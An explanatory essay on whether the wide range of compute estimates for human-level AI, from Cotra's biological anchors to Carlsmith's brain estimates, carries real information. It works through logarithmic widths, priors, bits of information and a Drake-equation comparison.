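# Is the Range of Compute Estimates for Human-Level AI Narrow Enough to Be Informative?

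## What is being estimated, and why is it stated in powers of ten?

AI forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation it would take to build a system that does what people do. The best-known attempt, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), starts from figures ranging from about 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to about 1e41. Readers disagree about whether such a range shows ignorance or is a strong constraint.

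Scott Alexander described both reactions in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His optimist is pleased that no method gave an estimate as low as 5 operations or as high as 10^9999. His pessimist notes that the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of a hundred million billion, and concludes that this "barely constrains our expectations at all". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, posted on the same blog in February 2026, Alexander argued that the extreme figures roughly cancel and that the plausible middle has held up. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues instead that the compute requirement was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Judging between them requires a handful of terms, several of which are easy to mix up.

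### Operations, rates and factors of ten

A FLOP is one floating-point operation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020), which Cotra drew on, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a string of digits times a scaling factor. FLOP measures a total amount of computation and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures a rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

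The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, performs roughly 4e17 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would take about a month to perform 1e24 FLOP. Performing 1e41 FLOP would take about 8 quadrillion years, more than half a million times the age of the universe.

The unit also leaves out a computer's memory and whether it can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, and warns that we can't tell from his figures which actual machines would do the job.

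An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A coffee costs about $3, a bicycle $300, a car $30,000 and a house $300,000. On an ordinary ruler with the house one metre from zero, the car is at ten centimetres, the bicycle at one millimetre, and the coffee at a hundredth of a millimetre, too close to zero to see. On a logarithmic ruler, every factor of ten is one step of the same length, so the bicycle is two steps from the coffee, the car two steps from the bicycle, and the house one step from the car. All four are visible, and the distance between any two shows how many times as much one costs as the other.

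Compute estimates suit a logarithmic scale for two reasons. First, forecasters build them by multiplication. Cotra's lower figure multiplies a rate for the brain of about 1e15 FLOP/s by the roughly 1e9 seconds of growing up, which gives about 1e24 FLOP because the exponents add (15 + 9 = 24). If the rate is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the product, and that error is two powers of ten whatever the size of the estimate. Second, the supply of compute also grows by multiplication. At a constant yearly growth factor, going from 1e25 to 1e26 takes as long as going from 1e35 to 1e36, although the second step adds ten billion times as many operations.

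### Running a system and training it

Running compute is the FLOP/s a finished system needs to operate, and training compute is the total FLOP its developers use to produce it. In today's machine learning, training a system takes vastly more FLOP than running it once, because training consists of running the system over and over. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the process as massive trial and error, in which the network guesses, receives the right answer, and adjusts its internal wiring slightly before the next example. Carlsmith gives figures for the image classifier ResNet-152, which takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

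This is why a computer powerful enough to run a human-level system may be nowhere near powerful enough to create one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, on the basis of when computers would reach his estimate for the brain, about 1e13 FLOP/s. The hardware turned up on time, in 2008, and the AI did not. Astral Codex Ten offers the explanation that Cotra could give: Moravec had priced the running of the system and left out the training. (Moravec did know that software was a separate problem, as Carlsmith points out, but he expected hardware to set the pace.)

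A range for running compute and a range for training compute should never be set side by side. Carlsmith finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible as enough to match the brain; Cotra's figures start at 1e24 FLOP. Someone who overlooks the "/s" might conclude that the two authors disagree by at least seven orders of magnitude. They don't disagree at all, since Carlsmith's rate is an input to Cotra's total. In her model,

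training FLOP = (FLOP per second of the system's experience) × (seconds of experience in training).

The widths aren't comparable either. A training estimate includes the uncertainty about the running rate, plus the uncertainty about how much experience the system needs. Carlsmith's narrower range doesn't show that he is the more confident forecaster, because he is estimating only the running rate, which is easier.

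### Why a requirement needs a date

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. For example, Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with about one forty-fourth of the original training compute. An estimate of the compute needed to match AlexNet must therefore specify which year's methods are used.

The same holds for human-level AI. Cotra says that her distribution is for the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and that the distribution for any later year would put more probability on small amounts of compute. To keep the target fixed as methods improve, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. In his report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Cotra's and Carlsmith's work,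 Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference. Astral Codex Ten cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that physical training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Suppose a system required 1e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Six years of threefold annual gains would reduce that to about 1.4e30, nearly three orders of magnitude lower. If the requirement instead halved every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, it would fall only by a factor of four to eight. Comparing the raw FLOP of a 2026 training run with a requirement in 2020 terms therefore introduces an error of between a factor of four and a factor of several hundred, even before considering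 any uncertainty about brains.

Effective compute assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to produce human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later discoveries only reduce that amount. Davidson lists this assumption among the limitations of his framework. If human-level AI needs an idea that no amount of computation with 2020 methods could replace, then the compute requirement in 2020 terms doesn't exist.

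### Which system is the target?

"Human-level AI" is a loose term for a set of abilities. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* points out that a system that can do everything a human can might have to beat all humans, the best tenth of them, or only the median one. Davidson defines the term more tightly as AI that performs practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Carlsmith instead considers whatever tasks a generic human brain can perform, and takes the software as given.

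"Transformative AI", the TAI of Cotra's title, is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra made this concrete as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Karnofsky's version centres on AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

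Either can occur without the other. A collection of narrow programs might transform the economy before any single system matches a person at every kind of task. A system that does match a person might change little at first if it were so expensive that its owners could run only a few copies. Davidson accounts for this second possibility in his definitions by distinguishing the tasks AI can perform from those it can automate, where automation also requires enough copies to replace the people doing the work.

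The choice of target may change the estimate a lot. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about four orders of magnitude more effective training compute than AI able to do a fifth of them (weighted by economic value), and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The biological figures are too coarse to reflect such differences. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's work, Epoch AI suspected that she would have used the same figures under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. Some of the apparent disagreement about compute may therefore be disagreement about what the AI must be able to do.

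### Probability over an exponent

Cotra's result is a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of her belief over the possible answers. The horizontal axis is the exponent, so the curve shows, for example, how likely she thinks it is that the requirement lies between 1e30 and 1e31 FLOP.

The median of a distribution is the value with half the probability on each side. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so an author who gives one sees a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above.

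The simplest distribution to reason with is the log-uniform, which gives every order of magnitude in its range the same probability. If the range runs from L to U, then

P(the value lies between a and b) = log(b/a) / log(U/L).

Cotra's "horizon length" is how much experience, in seconds of the model's own time, it takes to tell whether one attempt at a task went well. In her "short" case, this length is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 seconds, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 seconds each get a third of the probability.

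Her curve for total training compute is not log-uniform, but treating it as if it were is instructive. If the probability were spread log-uniformly from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, each of the seventeen orders of magnitude would get about 6%. The median would be 10^32.5, or roughly 3e32 FLOP, and the 80% interval would run from about 5e25 to 2e39. Nobody who is unsure between 1e24 and 1e41 means that every equal-sized interval of FLOP is equally likely, since that would put nine-tenths of the probability above 1e40 and leave only a one in a hundred million chance that the requirement is below 1e33.

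Averages are misleading for the same reason. The mean of the log-uniform version is about 2.6e39 FLOP, nearly seven orders of magnitude above its median, because a few enormous values dominate the average. Forecasters in this field therefore report medians.

### Three things called a range

People in this debate use the word "range" for three different things, so a width of, say, five orders of magnitude means something different in each case.

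The range can be the spread of different authors' best guesses. Carlsmith collected a group of published estimates for the brain that all multiply a number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by an average firing rate. They run from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. He notes that the estimates share this method and differ mainly in the two numbers being multiplied, so if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Such a spread can be narrow because everyone copied the same approach, and it doesn't come with a probability that the true value lies inside it.

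A range can also be one author's probability interval. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. These are statements of confidence, which later evidence can support or undermine.

Finally, there are hard bounds, which are values the answer cannot pass. The closest thing to one for the brain comes from physics. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Anders Sandberg calculated from this that the brain can perform no more than about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith thinks the compute required is unlikely to exceed this limit, but he doesn't consider the argument airtight. The limit is also only an upper bound. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs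 by studying the only bridge already standing, which can show that 100,000 bricks are enough but not how many fewer would do.

The range from 1e24 to 1e41 fits none of the three. Its ends are Cotra's estimates of two biological quantities, the computation in one human upbringing (1e24) and in the whole evolution of nervous systems (1e41). She based a hypothesis about the requirement on each. She centred the evolution hypothesis on 1e41 itself, but the lifetime hypothesis about three orders of magnitude above 1e24. She gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of 5% and the evolution hypothesis 10%, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that the requirement is larger than any of her hypotheses predict. So 1e41 was not a ceiling, and the seventeen orders of magnitude that trouble the pessimist are the distance between the starting points of two of her less favoured hypotheses.

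## How is the width of a range on a logarithmic scale measured?

The pessimist in Alexander's review divided the top of Cotra's range by the bottom and got a hundred million billion. That ratio is correct, but it is a poor measure of how much remains unknown. Suppose new evidence ruled out the upper half of the seventeen orders of magnitude, leaving 1e24 to about 3e32 FLOP. The ratio would fall by a factor of about 300 million, to about 300 million. Someone could correctly cite the first figure as the reduction in uncertainty, or the second as how far wrong the estimate might still be, but neither figure shows that the evidence eliminated half the orders of magnitude.

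Counting factors of ten conveys it directly. For a range from L to U,

width = log10(U / L),

so the evidence cuts the width from 17 to 8.5. Subtracting one end from the other would be worse than dividing. The difference between 1e41 and 1e24 is 1e41 for any practical purpose, and raising the lower end to 1e39, which eliminates fifteen of the seventeen orders of magnitude, would reduce that difference by only 1%.

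When forecasters multiply uncertain numbers, the widths of their ranges on a logarithmic scale add up, but the total overstates the uncertainty. For example, if two independent factors are each log-uniform over two orders of magnitude, their product can fall anywhere in a range of four orders. However, it reaches an end of that range only if both factors are at their lowest or both are at their highest, and the middle 80% of its distribution is only about 2.2 orders wide. Anyone who reports a width should therefore also report how much of the probability lies inside it.

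### Wide compared with what?

The number of orders of magnitude a range spans doesn't by itself measure how little someone knows, because it also depends on which quantity is being estimated. Someone who knows the edge length of a cubical crate to within a factor of ten knows its volume only to within a factor of a thousand. The range for the volume spans three orders of magnitude and the range for the edge spans one, although both reflect the same knowledge of the crate.

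The width of a range has to be judged against what people believed beforehand. A range of one order of magnitude for an adult's height, say from half a metre to five metres, adds no information because everyone already knows that adults fall within it. A range of the same width for the mass of an unnamed animal is informative, because animals range from less than a milligram to more than 100 tonnes, which is at least eleven orders of magnitude.

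Besides prior belief, the width of a range can be compared with how fast the quantity grows or with what a decision requires. Four orders of magnitude are four years' growth for a quantity that grows tenfold a year, and more than four centuries' growth for one that grows 2% a year. Even a very wide range can settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the relevant threshold. Comparison with prior belief is the most general of these tests, and the one with a ready-made unit.

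### Narrowing, counted in bits

One bit is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely possibilities, as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question does. Suppose a forecaster starts with a log-uniform belief over A orders of magnitude, and evidence narrows it to a log-uniform belief over B of them. The probability of each surviving order rises from 1/A to 1/B, and

information gained = log2(A / B) bits.

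Narrowing a range from 40 orders of magnitude to 20 gives log2(2) = 1 bit. Narrowing it from 20 to 4 gives log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, even though it eliminates fewer orders (16 instead of 20), because the gain depends on the proportion of the range that remains. The gains from successive steps add up, so narrowing from 40 to 4 gives about 3.3 bits. Evidence about the crate is also now worth the same number of bits whether we describe the crate by its edge or its volume. Halving the uncertainty about the edge, from one order to half an order, also halves the uncertainty about the volume, from three orders to one and a half, which is a gain of one bit in both cases.

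The formula holds only if the evidence leaves nothing outside the new range, and few forecasters are that sure. The general measure is relative entropy. If q(x) is the old probability density and p(x) the new one,

information gained = ∫ p(x) log2[p(x) / q(x)] dx.

This formula converts the factor by which each value's probability has risen or fallen into bits, then averages the results using the new probabilities. Suppose the range of four orders of magnitude is only an 80% interval, with the other 20% of the probability spread evenly over the remaining sixteen orders. The probability of each value inside the interval has risen fourfold (plus 2 bits), and the probability of each value outside has fallen to a quarter (minus 2 bits). The average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits, about half of the 2.3 bits that the simple formula gives for hard bounds of the same width.

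### The trouble with the starting range

A weakness of the formula is that whoever does the calculation chooses A, the width of the starting range. If a forecaster claims to have started with 400 orders of magnitude instead of 40, the gain rises by log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, whatever the final range, even though nobody has learned anything more about AI.

Alexander's two readers can be described in this way. The optimist's extremes, 5 and 10^9999 operations, amount to a starting range of about 9,998 orders of magnitude. The pessimist never took such figures seriously. The effect on the gain, if beliefs are log-uniform before and after, is large:

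| Starting range (orders of magnitude) | Bits gained by narrowing to 17 orders | Bits gained by narrowing to 4 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 2.32 |
| 40 | 1.23 | 3.32 |
| 400 | 4.56 | 6.64 |
| 9,998 | 9.20 | 11.29 |

The information gained by narrowing a range to seventeen orders of magnitude depends on how wide the range was to begin with. The optimist, who started with a much wider range, gains nine bits, while someone who started with twenty orders of magnitude gains almost none. Both calculations are correct, so the final width alone can't settle their disagreement.

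In every row, the narrower range gives about 2.1 bits more than the wider one, because A cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. We can therefore say how much more informative one estimate of a quantity is than another without agreeing on a starting range, as long as both estimates lie within it. Measuring how informative an estimate is on its own still requires choosing a starting range.

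### What could fix it?

Running compute has reasonable candidates for both ends of a starting range. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections between them. At one to a hundred operations per connection per second, its nervous system performs about 1e4 to 1e6 operations per second, and it would be very surprising if a system that did everything a human brain does needed less than that. Sandberg's calculation from the brain's energy use gives an upper end of about 2e22 operations per second. Neither is strictly a bound, but together they give a starting range of 16 to 18 orders of magnitude. Treating Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s as a firm range within it yields between 2.0 and 2.2 bits. The hundredfold uncertainty in the worm estimate changes the result by less than a fifth of a bit, so the starting range doesn't have to be exact to be useful.

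Training compute is harder to bound. Physics limits how fast a brain-sized object can compute on 20 watts, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a larger computer for longer, so the top of the range is poorly constrained. For the bottom, forecasters can point to amounts that developers have already used without success. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took about 3e23 FLOP and didn't produce human-level AI. This shows only that 3e23 FLOP was too little when used the way GPT-3 was trained, and some other method available in 2020 might have needed less.

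A starting range can also come from argument. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson considers a log-uniform distribution from 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP for artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. For the lower end, he assumes that developers would have to run such a system for at least two weeks to fix its faults. Two weeks is about 1e6 seconds, which at 1e15 FLOP/s gives 1e21 FLOP. The upper end is the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. Each of the twenty orders of magnitude gets 5% of the probability, or 4% after Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that 1e41 FLOP isn't enough.

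Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* suggests another way to find an upper bound. Kokotajlo asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. Anyone convinced that the answer includes transformative AI can set the bound about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020, or near 3e35 FLOP counting from GPT-3.

This measurement can easily become circular if the starting range already draws on the estimate being measured. Relative to Davidson's range, Cotra's span from 1e24 to 1e41 provides only 0.23 bits. But the top of Davidson's range is Cotra's own estimate for evolution, so the top of her span could not add information. The low score is evidence that Davidson had already absorbed her work, but it is little evidence about whether the work was informative to people who hadn't. A score in bits is meaningful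 only with a description of what the reader already knew.

### Equal shares for every order of magnitude

All these calculations start from a log-uniform prior. The statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed this form for unknown positive quantities in the 1930s. He gave a quantity σ a probability density proportional to 1/σ because the rule then keeps the same form if σ is replaced by a power of σ, as when the crate is measured by its volume instead of its edge.

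The physicist Edwin Jaynes found this a step in the right direction, but he didn't think that being positive was reason enough. What matters is ignorance of scale. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, imagines two people who observe the same process with clocks that run at different speeds. If the first person's rate is λ, the second person's is qλ, where q depends on the clocks. Neither has any idea of the time scale, so they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same density f. They are also describing the same physical process, so they must give the same probability to the same possibilities. Together these conditions require

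f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q,

and the only solution is f(λ) = constant/λ. The probability of a value between a and b is then proportional to ln(b/a). It depends only on the ratio, so the interval from 10 to 100 gets the same share as the interval from 1e30 to 1e31.

FLOP/s is such a rate, and the argument also works for total FLOP if the two people use different units of computation instead of different clocks. Elsewhere in his report, Davidson similarly treats each 1% increase in compute, rather than each extra FLOP, as a new attempt at building the system. He explains that only percentage increases reflect his deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort required.

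The derivation can't supply end points, however. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude above any positive number and infinitely many between it and zero. If each has the same nonzero probability, the total is infinite, but probabilities must total 100%. Jaynes accepted this. He regarded complete ignorance of scale as an idealisation, because changing the scale from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy would change every earthly problem. In practice people always know something about scale, and his argument applies only within the range where they don't. In the case of AI, no one familiar with computers would consider requirements of 1e3 FLOP and 1e30 FLOP equally likely.

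A uniform prior on FLOP itself, rather than on its logarithm, puts 90% of the probability in the top order of magnitude. It also implies odd values for how informative a finding would be. On Davidson's range, learning that the requirement is below 1e31 FLOP would provide about 33 bits of information, while learning that it is above 1e31 would provide about a ten-billionth of a bit. With a log-uniform prior, either finding would provide one bit.

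A uniform prior also gives different answers depending on how the question is worded. Suppose the question is how many human-level systems could be trained from scratch with 1e41 FLOP. If each system takes between 1e21 and 1e41 FLOP, the number is between 1 and 1e20. A uniform prior on this number puts 90% of the probability between 1e19 and 1e20 systems, which means that each takes between 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP, at the bottom of the compute range. A uniform prior on the compute per system puts nearly all of the probability at the top of that range. A log-uniform prior on the compute per system is also log-uniform on the number of systems, so it gives the same answer to both questions.

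The log-uniform prior is a reasonable default for someone who knows two end points and little else, but it isn't necessarily correct for AI. A forecaster with a reason to favour part of the range, as Cotra had for the middle of hers, should use that reason. Davidson averaged four compute-based models and gave the log-uniform one only a quarter of the weight.

### Why the gain in bits survives a change of unit

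Entropy, a standard measure in information theory, describes how spread out a single distribution is without comparing it to a prior. For a list of separate possibilities, it is the sum of −p log2 p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits.

For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral, −∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx, whose value depends on the unit of x. A log-uniform distribution from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP has an entropy of about 113 bits when x is in FLOP, 63 bits when x is in units of 1e15 FLOP, and −23 bits when x is in units of 1e41 FLOP. The distribution is the same each time, so none of these numbers can be a measure of ignorance about the requirement.

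The density p(x) is a probability per unit of x, so making the unit ten times as large makes every density ten times as large. Relative entropy uses the ratio of two densities, which stays the same because both change by the same factor. This holds for any smooth, one-to-one relabelling of x, including the switch from FLOP to orders of magnitude. Narrowing a belief from 40 orders of magnitude to 20 therefore adds one bit of information, whatever the unit.

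Jaynes pointed out that the integral version of entropy had never been derived. When he started from a list of separate points and packed them ever more densely, he arrived at a formula with p(x)/m(x) inside the logarithm, where m(x) is the density of the points. Up to a constant, m(x) is the prior for complete ignorance. For a scale-free quantity that prior is 1/x, and the corrected entropy of a log-uniform range is the logarithm of ln(U/L), where ln(U/L) is the width in orders of magnitude times a constant. So there is a theoretical case for counting orders of magnitude, as well as a practical one, though the choice of m(x), like the choice of a prior, remains an assumption.

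### A field with far wider ranges

Seventeen orders of magnitude look small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of how many civilisations the galaxy contains, which also come from multiplying guesses. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations, yet astronomers have seen no sign of any. This is the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute it to estimates that leave out uncertainty.

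The usual estimate comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Instead of a single best guess for each factor, Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution, log-uniform for every factor except the fraction of planets with life:

| Factor | Range | Width (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 2 |
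| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of those planets with life | Derived from the rate at which life starts | At least 200 for the rate |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
| Fraction of those that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 8 |

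Six of the factors have widths that add up to seventeen orders of magnitude, which happens to equal the width of Cotra's range. The uncertainty about the origin of life is much larger. The time available for life to start is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, and the volume of suitable chemical soup by twenty or more. The chance of the right molecules forming in a given volume and time is far more uncertain still. If a protein of moderate size had to find its shape by random search, it would need more than 1e200 times the present age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly only because evolution has selected ones that do, and nobody knows whether anything played that role before evolution began. The paper represents all this with a bell curve over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a median of one origin of life per planet. The authors chose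 that high median to make their own case harder.

A range of 200 orders of magnitude still supported a conclusion. The mean of N was 27 million civilisations, inflated by a few enormous values, while the median was 0.32. There was a 52% probability that N is below 1, which roughly means that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 38% probability that it is alone in the observable universe. Given these probabilities, the absence of any sign of other civilisations is not very surprising, and so is no longer a paradox.

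A toy example in the paper shows how much the answer can change when the uncertainty is carried through the calculation. In the example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it has none is about 4e-44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once.

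The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact width or centre of the distribution for life. Raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude has little effect, because ten orders are only a fifth of a standard deviation. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature still leaves a 41% probability that N is below 1. This robustness is a better defence of an uncertain starting range than any claim to have found the right one. Sandberg and colleagues contrast their approach with an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark, who treated the distance between neighbouring civilisations as log-uniform with no upper end. Mostly because it has no upper end, Tegmark's prior makes it nearly certain that the neighbours are out of reach once the galaxy turns out to be empty. Only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of the galaxy from that of the observable universe, and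 infinitely many lie beyond.

The Drake literature also shows that the spread of published guesses can badly understate the uncertainty. The published values of N run from 3e-4 to 1e8, about eleven orders of magnitude. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, thought a spread of eight orders was perhaps unprecedented for an equation in science, but Sandberg and colleagues thought it was too narrow. When they randomly recombined the published guesses for each factor, the low tail alone covered more than 30 orders of magnitude, and the probability of an otherwise empty galaxy was 30%. Most of the original authors had combined their guesses into a single number, and 64% of those numbers were above 100.

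## How far apart are the estimates of the brain's computation?

Published estimates of the human brain's computing power range from about 1e12 to about 1e43 operations per second, or 31 orders of magnitude. The range that Carlsmith finds most plausible, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, spans four. Much of the spread in the published estimates comes from measuring different things, and the rest comes from real disagreement about how brains work. Carlsmith's report is a good place to start separating the two because it compares four methods, shows the arithmetic and reports the views of the more than 30 experts he consulted.

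### Counting spikes

When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse (a spike) travels to its synapses, and each synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the neuron on the other side. Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling this signalling in enough detail to match what the brain can do. The core of the estimate is

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

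| Factor | Low | High | Width (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 | 4 |

Half of the range's width comes from the number of FLOP per spike. The low value is one FLOP, for adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. The high value is large enough to cover the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, with some room for other complications.

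Energy use limits how often neurons can fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times a second on average. By his figures, an average of 1.8 times a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Many earlier authors had assumed a rate of about 100 times a second.

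If the three factors were independent and each log-uniform over its range, their product would have an 80% chance of lying between about 1e14 and 1e16 FLOP/s. That interval is too narrow, because it allows for errors in the three numbers but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

A full model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This may take roughly as many updates per second as the synapses do. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less. For 1e11 neurons, Carlsmith gets 1e13 FLOP/s if each is as simple as a unit in an artificial neural network. He gets 1e15 with a compact model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, and 1e17 with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through the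 cell's membrane.

For learning, he allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which again gives at most 1e17 FLOP/s. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little. His main reasons are that most neuroscientists treat these signals as secondary and that many of them are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes.

The estimates of the compute needed for synapses, firing and learning all fall in about the same range, but this agreement doesn't confirm the range because, as Carlsmith explains, he didn't analyse them independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and then noted that a margin of 10 to 100 would cover various complications.

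### What the range leaves out

Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the required compute rises to between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP/s.

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, could raise the figure much further. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network had seven layers and used about 2e10 FLOP/s, so 1e11 such neurons would take about 2e21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents through one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith considers the result interesting but not strong evidence, because the work was new and unpublished,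 the researchers thought a smaller network might suffice, and matching the brain's abilities may not require predicting individual spikes so precisely.

The estimate could also be far too high. If someone applied the same method to a computer chip they didn't understand, they might count one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. Nvidia's V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 ticks per second, which would give 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way if the brain uses large groups of unreliable neurons to represent single quantities. There is some evidence that it does, since about ten variables may account for the pattern of activity in local networks of thousands of neurons.

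Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller figures more convincing. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough, which is also roughly his median for one particular type of brain model. But he puts the level that he is more than 90% sure is enough at 1e21, four orders of magnitude above the top of his plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17. That range is therefore not an 80% interval, and it provides less than the two bits or so of information that a firm range would.

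### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach, the functional method, starts from a part of the nervous system whose work a computer can already do. Moravec chose the retina, which processes images before passing them on through about a million nerve fibres. His experience with robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections per fibre per second:

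1e6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second.

The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. Moravec rounded this ratio to 100,000, which gives about 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain, the figure Carlsmith reports. According to Astral Codex Ten, Moravec based his prediction for 2010 on a figure ten times lower. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

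But the retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in brightness. Researchers have since trained neural networks to reproduce the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole retina would take about 1e13 FLOP/s based on a model of salamander cells, or 1e14 FLOP/s based on a model of primate cells.

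The estimates for the retina span five orders of magnitude. The scaling factor adds another three, because the brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. The combined range is 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, or eight orders of magnitude, twice as many as the mechanistic range. Carlsmith gives little weight to the upper part. The salamander network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, while some programs that recognise objects in much larger colour images use no more. This suggests that the retina networks are bigger than necessary.

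Those object-recognition programs provide a comparison with the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, roughly matches human accuracy on a standard test and needs about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If classifying images at that rate were 1% of the brain's work, the whole brain would need 1e12 FLOP/s, and if it were 0.001%, 1e15 FLOP/s.

Nobody knows the right fraction, because the visual cortex does much more than recognize objects. In mice, activity in the primary visual cortex also reflects the animal's movements. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, and the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith therefore treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

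### Energy and communication

Sandberg's physical limit of about 2e22 irreversible operations per second assumes a minimum energy of 1.3e-21 joules per operation, which looks too low by a factor of about two. The standard formula, kT ln 2, gives 3.0e-21 joules at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7e21 operations per second.

The correction hardly matters, because the brain probably operates far below either figure. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. The limit is unreliable as a bound on FLOP/s because some physical processes use very little energy but take a great many FLOP to simulate.

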